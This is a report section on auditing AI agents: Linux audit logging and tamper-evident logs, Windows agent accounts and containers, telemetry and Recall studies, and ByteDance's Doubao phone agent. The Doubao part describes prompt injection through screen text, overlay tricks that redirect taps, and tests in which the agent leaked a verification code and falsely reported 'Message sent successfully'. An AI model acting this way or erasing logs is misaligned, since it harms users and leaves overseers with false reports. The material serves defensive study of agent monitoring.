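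Someone with root can turn auditing off with a single command. To prevent this, the administrator can lock the configuration at startup. According to Ubuntu, the kernel then refuses and records any attempt to change it, and only a restart removes the lock. Red Hat's *Audit Record Types* shows that stopping the program that saves the log also leaves a record. SUSE's *Introducing an audit rule set* adds rules that record every attempt to open the log itself. These measures work well against an agent that disables logging as a side effect of some other task, but an attacker with root can still delete the log, including the record of the deletion.

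Sending the records to another machine, where the agent has no account, is safer. Arch Linux's *AUDISP-REMOTE(8)* documents a plugin for this, which is included in Linux's audit software. The administrator has to decide what happens if the connection fails. According to the manual from an older Debian release, the plugin only wrote a warning to the local log by default, but could also shut the computer down. It left Kerberos authentication and encryption off unless the administrator enabled them. A second machine also helps if the auditor distrusts the administrator, as long as the administrator doesn't control that machine.

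A copy elsewhere still leaves a short gap, because a record waits in a queue before the system stores or sends it. An attacker who gains root quickly enough can remove the evidence while it is waiting, as Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, explain. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Logging to the Danger Zone*, had studied this race and possible defences. Nitro, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, uses eBPF to sign each record inside the kernel at the moment of the event. If *M*ᵢ is the record and *K*ᵢ a secret key, the new tag is:

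*T*ᵢ = Sign(*K*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₁)

Nitro then computes the next key and overwrites the old one. An agent that gains root after record 500 finds only the key for record 501 and can't work backwards to the earlier keys. The auditor keeps the starting secret on another machine, so if the agent alters record 480, the auditor can recompute the tags and get a different final result. The agent can still forge everything from record 501 onwards. Tags also can't restore deleted records, so Nitro's design relies on the machine regularly sending its log elsewhere.

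### Lost, private and unread records

A log can also lose records when nobody attacks it. If events arrive faster than the system can save them, the queue fills up and the kernel discards the rest. Ubuntu's manual gives a default limit of 64 waiting records. The audit subsystem counts the lost records, so an auditor can see that the log is incomplete. An administrator can also set the machine to halt when the queue overflows, though few people would accept that on a laptop.

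Zhao and colleagues, who developed Nitro, ran stress tests in which rival logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of the records, while Nitro lost almost none. The loads were much heavier than an ordinary desktop produces. But an agent that compiles a large program can cause a burst of events, and an attacker could cause one deliberately to hide a single file access. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping each process's records separate, so that one process can't crowd out the others. The paper's system slowed programs by 6.58% on average.

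Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* that existing systems designed to survive an attacker who controls the operating system fail to record most of the attack's events. A log with no suspicious records is therefore weak evidence that an agent did nothing wrong, unless the auditor also checks how many records were lost and confirms that the audit rules were active.

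Recording more detail makes the log a risk. The arguments of a command can include a password, file names can reveal an illness or a lawsuit, and AgentSight and AgentLoupe also copy the conversation with the model, including the text of any invoice the client sends. Someone who steals such a log may learn more than the agent's provider did. The administrator can limit the damage by recording only the agent's account, restricting who can read the log and deleting old entries. The administrator can also leave out the conversation, as Agent-Warden does, and accept a less complete explanation of the agent's actions.

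Few people will read even a short log. Linux comes with a tool called aureport that produces summaries, and Grubb advises administrators to label each rule with its purpose so that they can later list, for instance, only the files a user tried and failed to open. This suits trained administrators, but everyone else needs software to read the log for them, and there is still little evidence that AI models do this well. The models in AgentSight and AgentLoupe flagged the three staged attacks they were given, but neither paper reports how often they flag harmless work, which matters because users who get a false alarm every day will soon ignore the alarms.

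A simple rule can check some of an agent's actions without an AI model. The user plants a canary file that no legitimate task requires, such as a list of fake passwords, and sets the audit subsystem to record every attempt to open it. A small program sends an alert when a record appears. Backup and search programs may open the file too, so the rule should cover only the agent's account. The rule won't catch an agent that misuses the forty invoices, but it uses almost no resources and a person can understand the alert.

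### The same methods on closed systems

Some closed operating systems can also record system activity. Windows event logs can record each new process, and Microsoft has developed a version of eBPF for Windows. macOS offers security programs a stream of events about processes and files, but Apple decides which developers may use it. iPhone owners can't install a system-wide recorder of this kind.

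Open source code doesn't guarantee that a device's owner can monitor an agent. Android phones run a Linux kernel, and Android itself uses eBPF, but an ordinary owner doesn't have root access, so they can't load a monitor or write audit rules. The owner of a Windows PC can therefore record more of what an agent does than the owner of a typical Android phone, even though Android has far more published source code.

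Published source code helps an auditor judge how complete a recording is. Anyone can read the Linux kernel's source to find out which operations an audit rule covers, and could discover the separate path through io_uring even if no manual mentioned it. On Windows or macOS, an auditor has to rely on the maker's documentation, reverse engineering, or tests that perform a known action and check whether a record appears.

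## Windows: agent accounts, audit logs and diagnostic data

Windows 11 can automatically create a separate account for an AI agent, which helps users tell the agent's actions from their own. On Linux, users have to create that account themselves. Microsoft announced the Windows design in October 2025 in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), along with Copilot Actions, an agent that works on local files and clicks, types and scrolls in the user's applications. Because Windows is closed, outsiders know the design mainly from Microsoft's descriptions and from tests on their own machines.

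### A separate account and workspace

The design depends on a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the machine, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). Once it is on, Windows gives each agent a standard account, which has no administrator rights. The agent works in its own workspace, a second Windows session with a separate desktop, while the user keeps working in the first session. The user can watch the agent and take over.

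The agent's account has limited access to the user's personal files. It can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, Windows let agents read and write files in all six whenever the setting was on. In preview builds from December 2025, Windows prompts the user first, and for each agent the user can choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow".

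That choice covers all six folders together. A user who keeps forty invoices and last year's tax return in Documents can't use it to share only the invoices. The user could instead refuse access to the six folders and share just the invoice folder with the agent's account, as they would with a relative who uses the same computer. The agent can also open any folder that every account on the computer can access.

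Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a signature from a trusted source, so that it can revoke a malicious agent's signature. The signature shows who published the program but doesn't prove that the program is safe, since the backdoored xz releases also had a genuine signature.

Agents can also work through connectors, programs that each give them one ability, such as searching files or changing system settings. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), every call to a registered connector passes through a proxy in Windows that checks the caller, applies the administrator's policies and logs the interaction. Company administrators can switch off connectors and workspaces on all their machines through Intune, Microsoft's device management service. They can also relax the rules with a bypass policy, described in Microsoft's *Preparing for what’s next* (2025), that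 lets developers test connectors that don't meet the usual requirements.

### What the event log can distinguish

When someone signs in, Windows creates an access token containing the account's identifier, and every program they start receives a copy. Windows checks the token when a program tries to open a file. If auditing is on, it also writes the identifier into the Security log, the part of the Windows event log that covers access and sign-ins. The table shows which account the log would name if an agent and its user both opened the same invoice:

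| What happened | Event number | Agent has its own account | Agent runs in the user's session |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts PowerShell | 4688 | Agent | User |
| The agent opens invoice 017 | 4663 | Agent | User |
| The user opens invoice 017 | 4663 | User | User |

With a separate account, an investigator can filter the log by the agent's name. If the agent runs in the user's session instead, all three events carry the user's name and the same logon ID, a number that Windows gives to each sign-in.

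Coding agents usually run in the user's session. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* points out that a program normally inherits the rights of the account that started it, and so do the PowerShell or Python processes an agent starts. In the log, a PowerShell command from the agent looks much like one the user typed. The audit events also name the program, and event 4688 names the program that started it, so an investigator may be able to trace a command back to the agent. This takes extra work, and it fails if any process in the chain is missing from the log.

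Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a partial remedy. A coding agent such as GitHub Copilot stays in the user's session, but its processes and tokens "can be tagged for attribution". Microsoft also says there that Entra, its identity service for organisations, "will help distinguish agent actions from human actions", and the document still used the future tense on 25 November 2026.

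A separate local account doesn't help distinguish the agent's actions from the user's on someone else's server. If the agent sends an email from the user's webmail account, the mail provider records the user as the sender. The account name also doesn't show why the agent opened a file. The monitoring tools for Linux record the conversation with the model to try to capture that reason.

Windows also leaves much of this recording off by default. To log file access, an administrator has to enable the audit policy and then mark the folders to watch. Recording full command lines requires another setting. The Security log normally holds about 20 MB, and once it is full, new events overwrite the oldest. If a home user turns on the agent workspace and changes nothing else, the log may therefore contain little about which files the agent read.

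Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would build Sysmon into Windows. Sysmon is Microsoft's free tool for recording new processes, network connections and some file changes in more detail. Microsoft began testing the built-in version in early 2026. It is also off by default.

### A tamper-evident log in principle

In its principles for agents, Microsoft says that they must be able to produce logs of their activities and that "Windows should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log." Auditors could compare such a log with the agent's own.

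Neither of Microsoft's November 2025 announcements lists a tamper-evident log among the features it released, and *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft's June post for the Build conference, doesn't list one either. The ordinary Security log gives weaker protection because an administrator can erase it, although a standard account can't. When someone clears the log, Windows records that they did so, but that record doesn't restore the events.

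At Build, Microsoft introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer lists the files and network addresses an agent may reach, and Windows enforces the list. A process container runs inside the user's session and restricts what the agent's code can open. A session container has its own account and desktop, and Windows attributes everything that happens in it to a local or Entra identity.

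Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes the finished version, which Microsoft released on 7 October 2026. An MXC container can run in one of three modes. "Enforcement" blocks whatever the rules forbid, "learning" blocks it and records the attempt in a report, and "permissive" allows it but still records it. The reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

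These reports are useful for adjusting the rules but are a poor substitute for an audit log, because they list only what the rules forbid. If the rules let the invoice agent use the whole Documents folder and the agent opens last year's tax return there, the report won't show it.

By late November 2026, the main parts had reached different stages:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Agent accounts and workspace | Previews from late 2025 |
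| MXC process and session containers | Released October 2026 |
| MXC containers with hardware virtualisation | Experimental in October 2026 |
| Intune rules for process containers | Promised "soon" in October 2026 |
| Entra attribution for local coding agents | Still in the future tense in November 2026 |
| Tamper-evident log of agent actions | Stated as a principle |

*Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported the promise about Intune. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) also lists the identity controls among what Microsoft left for later. Microsoft may have made progress on some of this at the Ignite conference in November, where it extended agent identity and governance across Entra and its security product, Defender, according to InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026).

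MXC protects users only if an agent's maker adopts it, and only for the tasks the agent runs inside it. GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex already support it, and Clubic lists Claude Code among the agents due to add support.

### Who can read the records

A home user can watch the agent in its workspace and look up its permissions in Settings. To read the Security log, they need administrator rights, which the owner of a home computer normally has. They also need to know which events to look for, since Microsoft's event viewer was made for professionals.

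Company administrators can see much more. Microsoft says they can use their normal event-log tools to observe actions taken under agent accounts. A separate set of events covers connectors and lists calls made in the workspace, errors and registry updates. Companies can copy events to a central server as they occur. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei* reports that Defender for Endpoint can also record process, file and network activity inside Linux containers on Windows and link it to the host machine.

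The event log stays on the machine unless someone forwards it. But if a company uses Defender, Agent 365 (Microsoft's service for managing agents) or Purview (its compliance service), Microsoft's servers process the records. Microsoft also rents out cloud PCs for agents to work on, and its *Security overview* promises "compliance visibility across every agent action" on those machines.

For *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), Tobias Asböck, an outside administrator, blocked agents in Microsoft 365 and then searched the Purview log for his own actions. The log included some of the blocks and the change that disabled third-party agents, but nothing about Microsoft's prebuilt agents or SharePoint agents, even when he had blocked them. He tested changes that administrators make to cloud agents, so his results don't show what Purview records about an agent on a PC.

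### Required and optional diagnostic data

Windows also sends telemetry to Microsoft, which calls it diagnostic data. Required diagnostic data covers the device, its settings and whether it is working properly. Users of the Home and Pro editions can't turn it off through the settings, whereas organisations with the Enterprise or Education edition can. Optional diagnostic data adds details such as how people use applications and which websites they visit in Microsoft's browser. After a crash, it can also include the contents of memory, which Microsoft warns may contain parts of a file the user was working on.

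Choosing the lowest level of diagnostic data doesn't limit what an agent sends to a model on Microsoft's servers, such as the text of an invoice or a picture of the agent's desktop.

Since 2018 Microsoft has offered the Diagnostic Data Viewer, a free application that displays the telemetry events on the user's own machine. The viewer shows only events recorded after the user turns on data viewing, and the user can search them. Each event appears as structured text with a name and a list of values, though many of the names mean little to anyone outside Microsoft.

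The viewer is good for seeing what Microsoft collects openly. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft collects nothing else, because it gets its data from the telemetry system it is supposed to check. A network capture can't easily settle the question, since Windows uses certificate pinning for diagnostic data and an ordinary proxy can't decrypt it. An outsider has to inspect the running telemetry service to read the contents independently.

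### The German study of Windows 10

The security firm ERNW examined Windows 10 version 1607, in a long-term business edition, for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The BSI published the results in November 2018 as part of a project called SiSyPHuS. The analysts disassembled the telemetry service, followed it in a debugger while it ran, and recorded its network connections.

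They found that the service collected events from a general recording system inside Windows, to which hundreds of components can report. It collected events from only a handful of these sources at the lowest of the four telemetry levels and from more than 400 at the highest. It also downloaded its configuration from Microsoft while running, so Microsoft could change its settings remotely, as with the server-side flags in Grok Build and Claude Code.

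The BSI concluded that users could stop the telemetry completely but that ordinary users would find it difficult. It published instructions for disabling the service and blocking the servers' addresses. The study focused on how Windows collects and sends the data and didn't explain the meaning of every event.

In a narrower laboratory test, reported in November 2020, Germany's data protection authorities found that Windows 10 Enterprise sent no telemetry at the lowest of its four telemetry levels. They treated the result as provisional because an update could change the behaviour. Microsoft has since reduced the levels to three (off, required and optional), and it ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025. The German work is still the best public explanation of the telemetry mechanism, but it doesn't show what a current Windows 11 machine sends.

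### The Dutch assessments

The Dutch data protection authority found in October 2017 that Windows 10 broke the law, because Microsoft didn't clearly tell users what it collected or obtain valid consent. Microsoft changed the setup screens and introduced the Diagnostic Data Viewer in the April 2018 update. In August 2019 the authority said that Microsoft had kept its promises, but that it had also found new, possibly unlawful, data collection. It referred these findings to the Irish regulator, which supervises Microsoft in the EU. The Irish regulator does not appear to have published a decision on them.

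The Dutch government also investigated as a customer. In November 2018 the consultancy Privacy Company assessed the business versions of Office for the government's central negotiating team and found eight high privacy risks. Office could send between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event to Microsoft, compared with 1,000 to 1,200 for Windows 10. Some of the Office data included email subject lines, or sentences that someone had run through the spelling checker or translator. Users could not see the data or turn off its collection.

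Microsoft responded by adding settings to limit Office telemetry and a way to view it, and by agreeing to a contract that restricted what it could use the Dutch government's data for. A new assessment in July 2019 found that these measures had removed the known high risks from the desktop version of Office, but not from the web and mobile versions. For Windows 10 Enterprise, the assessors advised administrators to choose the lowest telemetry level.

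Privacy Company then assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Office, for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and colleges. In December 2024 it found four high risks, and SURF advised its members not to use Copilot. Microsoft did not fully explain what data it collected about users, and it gave incomplete answers when people asked to see their own data. Copilot could also produce false statements about real people.

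SURF lowered the rating in September 2025, after Microsoft improved its documentation and its answers to such requests. SURF found no remaining high risks but still saw two medium ones: Copilot's answers could contain inaccurate personal data, and Microsoft kept some usage data for 18 months. It told institutions to be cautious about using Copilot. The assessment covers Copilot in Office, not Copilot Actions or other agents on Windows.

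### Recall

Recall, which Microsoft announced in May 2024 for a new class of PC, shows how far outsiders can check a closed feature. It saves a screenshot every few seconds and stores its text in a database, so that users can search for things they have seen. Microsoft said the data was encrypted and stayed on the device.

Researchers began testing before the new PCs went on sale, using an unofficial tool that made Recall run on other hardware. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, found that the database was an ordinary file in the user's folders. Disk encryption protected it if someone stole a switched-off laptop, but once the user signed in, any program running as that user could read the text. Alexander Hagenah published TotalRecall, a program that copied the database and searched it for chosen words, and James Forshaw of Google showed that an attacker didn't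 need administrator rights to read the database.

Microsoft made Recall optional and postponed it, then described a new design in September 2024. Recall now encrypts the snapshots with keys that the computer's security chip protects. After the user signs in through Windows Hello with a face, fingerprint or PIN, Recall decrypts the snapshots inside an enclave, a region of memory that even an administrator's programs can't read. Microsoft said an outside firm had tested the design, but it didn't publish the firm's report. It made Recall generally available in April 2025.

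Journalists could test Recall's new privacy filter without any special tools. In December 2024 Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware typed a credit card number and a password into Notepad, filled in a loan form with a social security number, and entered card details on a web page he had made. Recall saved all of them with the filter on, though it skipped the payment pages of two real shops. When Piltch repeated the test for The Register in August 2025, the filter still missed some card numbers and passwords.

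In spring 2026 Hagenah re-examined the encryption with a tool called TotalRecall Reloaded. He found no break in the enclave, but it passes decrypted snapshots to an ordinary Windows program that displays them, and he could insert his own code into that program without administrator rights. His tool waited for the user to open Recall and sign in, then copied the data the program received. Microsoft replied that this was consistent with the intended protections and did not cross a security boundary. The redesign is a clear improvement because a thief can no longer just copy a readable file. It still doesn't fully protect the user from malicious software in their own session, where coding agents usually run.

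These researchers all worked without the source code or Microsoft's help. They could examine the files and the filter because both are on the user's machine, and they could repeat their tests after the redesign. Microsoft's promise that snapshots stay on the device is harder to confirm. The public tests don't appear to have detected Recall uploading snapshots, but each test covers only certain versions and settings.

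### Signal's objection

Signal, the non-profit that makes the encrypted messaging app of the same name, objected that Recall would save private messages after they had been decrypted for display. Encryption protects a message as it travels between devices, but the operating system that displays the message still has access to its text. When one person uses Recall, it can also save messages from people who never agreed to it and can't see whether it is on.

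In May 2025 Signal announced a countermeasure in a post called *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*. Its Windows application now uses a setting meant for copyrighted films, which makes Windows leave the application's window blank in screenshots. Users can confirm that it works by taking a screenshot. Signal warned that the setting could interfere with screen readers and magnifiers, which some disabled people need, and complained that Microsoft had given developers no better way to opt out.

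Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has extended the argument to agents. An agent that books a restaurant and tells the user's friends may need access to the user's calendar, browser, payment card and messages. She argues that an operating system that gives an agent all of these removes the separation between applications on which Signal's privacy depends. Signal wants such features to be off by default and wants developers to be able to block agents from accessing their applications.

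In its public defence of Recall, Microsoft says the feature is off until the user turns it on, processes snapshots locally, and lets the user exclude chosen applications and websites. Microsoft promises that agents will have limited rights and a distinct identity. In VentureBeat's *Microsoft remakes Windows for an era of autonomous AI agents*, Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, says Microsoft wanted the agent's session to have "transparency and auditability".

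The separate account partly addresses Signal's concern. Signal keeps its message database in the user's profile, outside the six shared folders, so an agent with its own account normally can't open the database or see the user's Signal window. Windows provides no such barrier against an agent running in the user's session. But all these protections, including Signal's blank window, rely on Windows to enforce them, so Microsoft's reply addresses concerns about a thief or a misbehaving agent better than the concern that Microsoft itself might change the rules in an update.

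### What institutions can check

The Dutch government could make a large contract depend on its terms, so it obtained what no individual customer could have demanded: new settings, limits on what Microsoft did with the data, and a right to audit whether Microsoft complied. Other customers benefited too, because Microsoft built the Office settings into the product. Only an auditor with access to Microsoft's records can check whether it keeps to the contractual limits.

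Regulators can go further because they don't need Microsoft's agreement. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules. The Commission hadn't specified clearly enough which data Microsoft could collect and why, or ensured adequate protection for data sent outside Europe. The Supervisor ordered changes, and in July 2025, after new contract terms and technical and organisational measures, it declared that the Commission complied. The public can read these decisions but can't repeat the Supervisor's check, whereas it could repeat a test of Recall.

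Enterprise tools such as Defender and Purview let a company record activity on its own machines that few home users will ever record. These records are most convincing when the company suspects an agent or an employee. They are weak evidence about Microsoft itself, because Microsoft writes the software and runs the servers behind it. To check Microsoft, the company can use its own network gateway to see which Microsoft servers its machines contact and how much they send, and to block the addresses it doesn't need. A patient home user can do the same with a suitable router, though blocking the wrong address may also stop security updates.

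## The Doubao phone: an agent with Android system permissions

In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with an agent built into its operating system, ZTE's version of Android. The agent, Doubao Mobile Assistant, takes a spoken request, such as ordering something online, and opens whichever apps it needs. It reads the screen, taps and types until the task is done. The phone went on sale on 1 December for 3,499 yuan (about $495), only to developers and people in the industry, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*.

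The Doubao agent works in apps where its user has already signed in, whereas a Windows agent can have its own account. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that banks could not distinguish the Doubao agent's actions from the user's. The agent also has permissions that the user never granted and can't easily withdraw, because they come from the phone's maker.

### Permissions that only the maker can grant

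Android sorts permissions into levels according to who can grant them:

| Level | Who grants it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Android, automatically on installation | Internet access |
| Runtime | The user, in a dialog | Camera, contacts, location |
| Special access | The user, on a settings page | Accessibility services, drawing over other apps |
| Signature | Android, if the app has the right signature | Injecting taps, silent screen capture |

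Developers sign every Android app with a key. When an app requests a signature permission, Android checks whether the same key signed both the app and the component that defined the permission. For permissions built into Android, that key belongs to the phone's maker. ByteDance therefore couldn't have obtained these permissions by publishing an ordinary app in a store and needed ZTE's cooperation.

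One of these permissions, INJECT_EVENTS, lets a program send taps, swipes and keystrokes to any app. Without it, a program can send them only to its own windows. READ_FRAME_BUFFER lets a program copy the picture on the screen, and CAPTURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT lets it receive the picture continuously. With CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT, the picture also includes windows that an app has marked as protected.

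Before Android 10, a maker could also give the capture permissions to certain preinstalled apps without the system signature. *受限的屏幕读取* ("Restricted screen reading"), a page from Google's Android Open Source Project, explains that Android 10 ended this to stop apps from silently reading the screen. An app now has to ask the user in a dialog every time, unless it has the signature permission.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University in Beijing examined the Doubao agent's permissions in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*. They report that AutoAction, the component that operates other apps, requests INJECT_EVENTS, READ_FRAME_BUFFER and CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT, along with permission to rearrange and close running tasks. Another component can record sound and list every installed app. The researchers call this combination "God Mode" because anyone who took over the agent would in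 effect control the phone.

### What Android's public source can settle

Google publishes the core of Android, mostly under licences that let phone makers change it and add closed parts. ZTE has to release its changes to the Linux kernel, but not its changes to most of the software that runs on top of it. ByteDance doesn't appear to have published the agent's source code. Google has also become less open about work in progress. Since March 2025 it has advised outsiders to build from the latest release instead of the development branch, and in 2026 it reduced its source releases to two a year.

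The public code is still useful because it shows what each permission would allow. Suppose the agent opens a banking app:

1. The bank's developers have set FLAG_SECURE on the window, which takes one line of code. Android Developers, Google's site for app programmers, explains that a screenshot of such a window comes out blank.
2. The agent opens the app on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in memory, so that the user can keep using the real one.
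3. If the agent created an ordinary virtual display, Android leaves the protected window out of the picture. If it created a "secure" one, the window appears. Android allows the secure option only to programs with CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT.

An option in ByteDance's closed code therefore determines whether the agent can see the bank's page. ZTE could also have changed how its version of Android handles FLAG_SECURE, and Google's public source code wouldn't show that change. An analyst can copy the agent's program files from the phone to see which permissions it declares, and can run a standard command to list those Android has granted. Neither method shows when or why the agent uses a permission.

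### The dispute over protected screens

The accusation that the agent photographs protected screens came from people who examined the phone soon after its release. Sohu Tech Products' *Inside the AI Phone* summarises a video by Lao Dai, a creator on the Chinese site Bilibili. According to this summary, the agent takes pictures directly from the graphics chip's memory without using Android's screenshot functions, and can capture protected video output, "potentially circumventing" the measures banks use against screenshots. The summary doesn't describe an actual capture of a protected page. Android's public source code reserves the permission to capture protected video output for software with the system signature, according to a Chinese developer's article, *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*. This confirms that the permission is powerful, but not that the agent used it to capture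 a bank's screens.

ByteDance replied on 13 December that these claims misunderstood the technology. According to a rough translation of its statement in GMT8Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025), the agent uses the native screenshot interface, obeys the protection that apps declare, and can't capture content such as a bank's secure keyboard. ByteDance added that the agent takes screenshots only after an instruction from the user.

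Zou and colleagues tested the agent on a protected page. The phone reported that the screenshot had failed, and the agent could not see the page. Their table of permissions nevertheless lists capturing secure screens as something the agent can do. The table describes what the permissions allow, so it can list a capability that the agent did not show in the test.

| | Protected screens | Screenshots in the cloud |
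|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent requests a permission that can include protected windows | ByteDance's servers could keep any screenshot they receive |
| Observed behaviour | The agent failed to capture a protected page in the Tsinghua test | Analysts reported uploads during tasks |
| Promise | ByteDance says the agent obeys apps' protection | ByteDance says it stores no screenshots after the task |

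The public evidence supports ByteDance's account of protected screens more than it supports the accusation. But the Tsinghua team published in February 2026, so its test may not show how the phone behaved in its first days. An update could also change the behaviour again.

Protection also covers less than many users would expect, because each app's developers choose which windows to mark. Sacks describes a viral video in which a user's other devices, signed in to Doubao, mirrored the phone and showed their bank balance. This is consistent with ByteDance's denial, since a bank may block screenshots of the password keyboard but not of the balance page.

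Anyone who can write a simple Android app could repeat the Tsinghua test after each update. The app needs two pages, each with a different canary phrase, and FLAG_SECURE on one of them. The tester asks the agent to read both pages aloud. If it recites the protected phrase, it has got past the protection. Silence is weaker evidence that the protection worked, because the agent might have captured the phrase and declined to repeat it.

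### What reaches ByteDance's servers

ByteDance acknowledged in a statement that screenshots leave the phone, saying that a model in the cloud uses them to understand the screen. Lao Dai found, according to Sohu Tech Products' summary of the analysis, that the phone sent a picture of about 250 KB to a ByteDance server every 3 to 5 seconds during a task. The server returned a command of about 1 KB telling the phone to perform one of seven actions, such as opening an app, tapping or swiping.

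These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a task reveals. Routine tasks in the Tsinghua tests took the standard version of the agent 441 seconds on average:

- one picture every 5 seconds: 441 ÷ 5 ≈ 88 pictures, or 22 MB
- one picture every 3 seconds: 441 ÷ 3 = 147 pictures, or 37 MB

The estimate combines two sources that measured different things, and Lao Dai's figures are second-hand. Still, a user who asks for one small errand probably sends dozens of pictures, including anything unrelated that appears on the agent's display.

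The security research company DARKNAVY also analysed the agent and found that in some situations it takes a screenshot, compresses it and uploads it for analysis, according to a summary by another security company, Positive Technologies (*AI‑powered smartphone*, 2026). Many apps don't block screenshots, so the images can contain private data.

ByteDance promised in its December statement not to keep these pictures. Its privacy whitepaper, available in English as Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), describes how this should work. For each session, the phone and the server agree on a one-time key that adds a second layer of encryption to private data. The server destroys both the key and the data once the model has answered.

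The promise is narrower than it may sound. Elsewhere in the whitepaper, ByteDance describes encrypted files that it stores in the cloud for each user, and says it retains "necessary" interaction data until that data expires. ByteDance says in one passage that the system's design keeps sensitive data out of training, but in another that it doesn't train on it "by default". The viral video is consistent with this narrower promise, because a bank balance could have reached the user's other devices in a synchronised reply from the agent even if ByteDance had deleted the screenshot. The original video is no longer online, but Sacks points to a screen recording on the Chinese social media site Little RedNote that outsiders can still examine.

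A proxy like the one cereblab used on Grok Build probably couldn't read this traffic, because the phone and the server check each other's certificates and the private data is encrypted twice. A researcher with root access could read the data before the phone encrypts it, as AgentSight does on Linux, but few phone owners have that access.

Even that would not show whether ByteDance deletes anything. ByteDance runs important cloud services in confidential-computing containers, where the processor keeps a program's memory separate from the rest of the server. But it says in the whitepaper that it is building remote attestation "over the long term", so in December 2025 outsiders couldn't verify which software was handling users' screenshots. Phala, a company that works on confidential computing, praises the design, but its praise can't replace a check of the servers.

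### Attacks through the screen

DARKNAVY also found that someone who controls part of the screen may be able to control the agent. The model may take text in a picture as an instruction. Also, if the screen changes after the agent sees a button but before it taps, the tap lands on a different button. An agent that waits several seconds for a remote model gives an attacker plenty of time to change the screen. A log of screen coordinates wouldn't show which button the agent had meant to press.

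Li Shi, a researcher at DARKNAVY, continued this work on a phone that isn't named in the abstract of his talk, *When AI starts to take actions*. He describes steering the agent into giving up messages, photos and its stored memories despite the built-in safeguards. The company behind the agent kept changing its defences in the cloud, but one attack still worked in February 2026. Shi learned something about those defences after gaining root access to the phone, which an ordinary tester can't do.

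The Tsinghua team had only the access of an ordinary owner, so it gave the Doubao agent tasks and watched the results. It reported several failures:

- The agent opened fake versions of WeChat and Gmail when the user asked for the real ones.
- While summarising an email, it tapped a suspicious link. When the link failed, it copied the address and opened it in a browser.
- Asked to forward the latest message, it forwarded a verification code to another person.
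- On a phone without a SIM card, it reported "Message sent successfully" although the screen showed that sending had failed.

The agent did refuse to delete email or transfer money. In another test, the researchers installed a malicious app with permission to draw over other apps. It displayed a false "Network Lag Detected" message only on the agent's virtual display, and the agent tapped the button. Someone who opened Gmail on the normal screen would not have seen the message. To investigate such an attack, the owner needs a record of what appeared on the agent's display. The agent's own summary isn't enough because it can be false, as its report about the SIM card was.

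### How often did the attacks work?

Zou and colleagues also ran 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a collection of tests for phone agents. They compared two versions of Doubao with Aura, their own design for an agent operating system:

| | Routine tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Average time for routine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Standard | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 441 seconds |
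| Doubao Pro | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 513 seconds |
| Aura | 33 of 35 (94.3%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 69 seconds |

The paper's abstract puts the success rate of attacks on Doubao at "about 40%", which matches the table, but its introduction puts it at "over 50%". The higher figure may exclude the ten tasks with hidden instructions, all of which both versions resisted. Without those tasks, the rates are 19 ÷ 35 ≈ 54% and 18 ÷ 35 ≈ 51%. If the higher figure does exclude them, the introduction compares Doubao's rate on 35 tasks with Aura's on 45.

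The word "attack" is also misleading here, because most of these tasks involve no outside attacker. The 35 others test whether the agent goes along with something harmful, such as a friendly comment on a hateful post. The thirteen tasks on private information are the most relevant to disclosure. The standard version failed seven of them and the Pro version five. In one, a user asked the agent to forward a memo containing a passcode, and the agent sent the passcode despite a note in the memo that it must not go into the message.

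Doubao may still be vulnerable to hidden instructions despite its perfect score. Zou and colleagues suspect that ByteDance had blocked known patterns, and DARKNAVY's results support that suspicion. Aura's scores aren't directly comparable with Doubao's, because the team ran Aura on a simulated phone with a different model, Gemini 3 Flash. The team also replaced the apps with mock versions that answered structured requests, so Aura never had to read a real screen.

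### A record that doesn't exist yet

The team's most important finding for this report is that attributed logging, a record of whether the user, the agent or another app performed each action, is not yet realised. The team explains that agents' records often disappear after a task or stay in plain text that malware can edit. That explanation covers phone agents in general and draws partly on earlier research. Testers who see only the screen can't know which logs ByteDance keeps on its servers, but those logs wouldn't help an owner who wants to check ByteDance.

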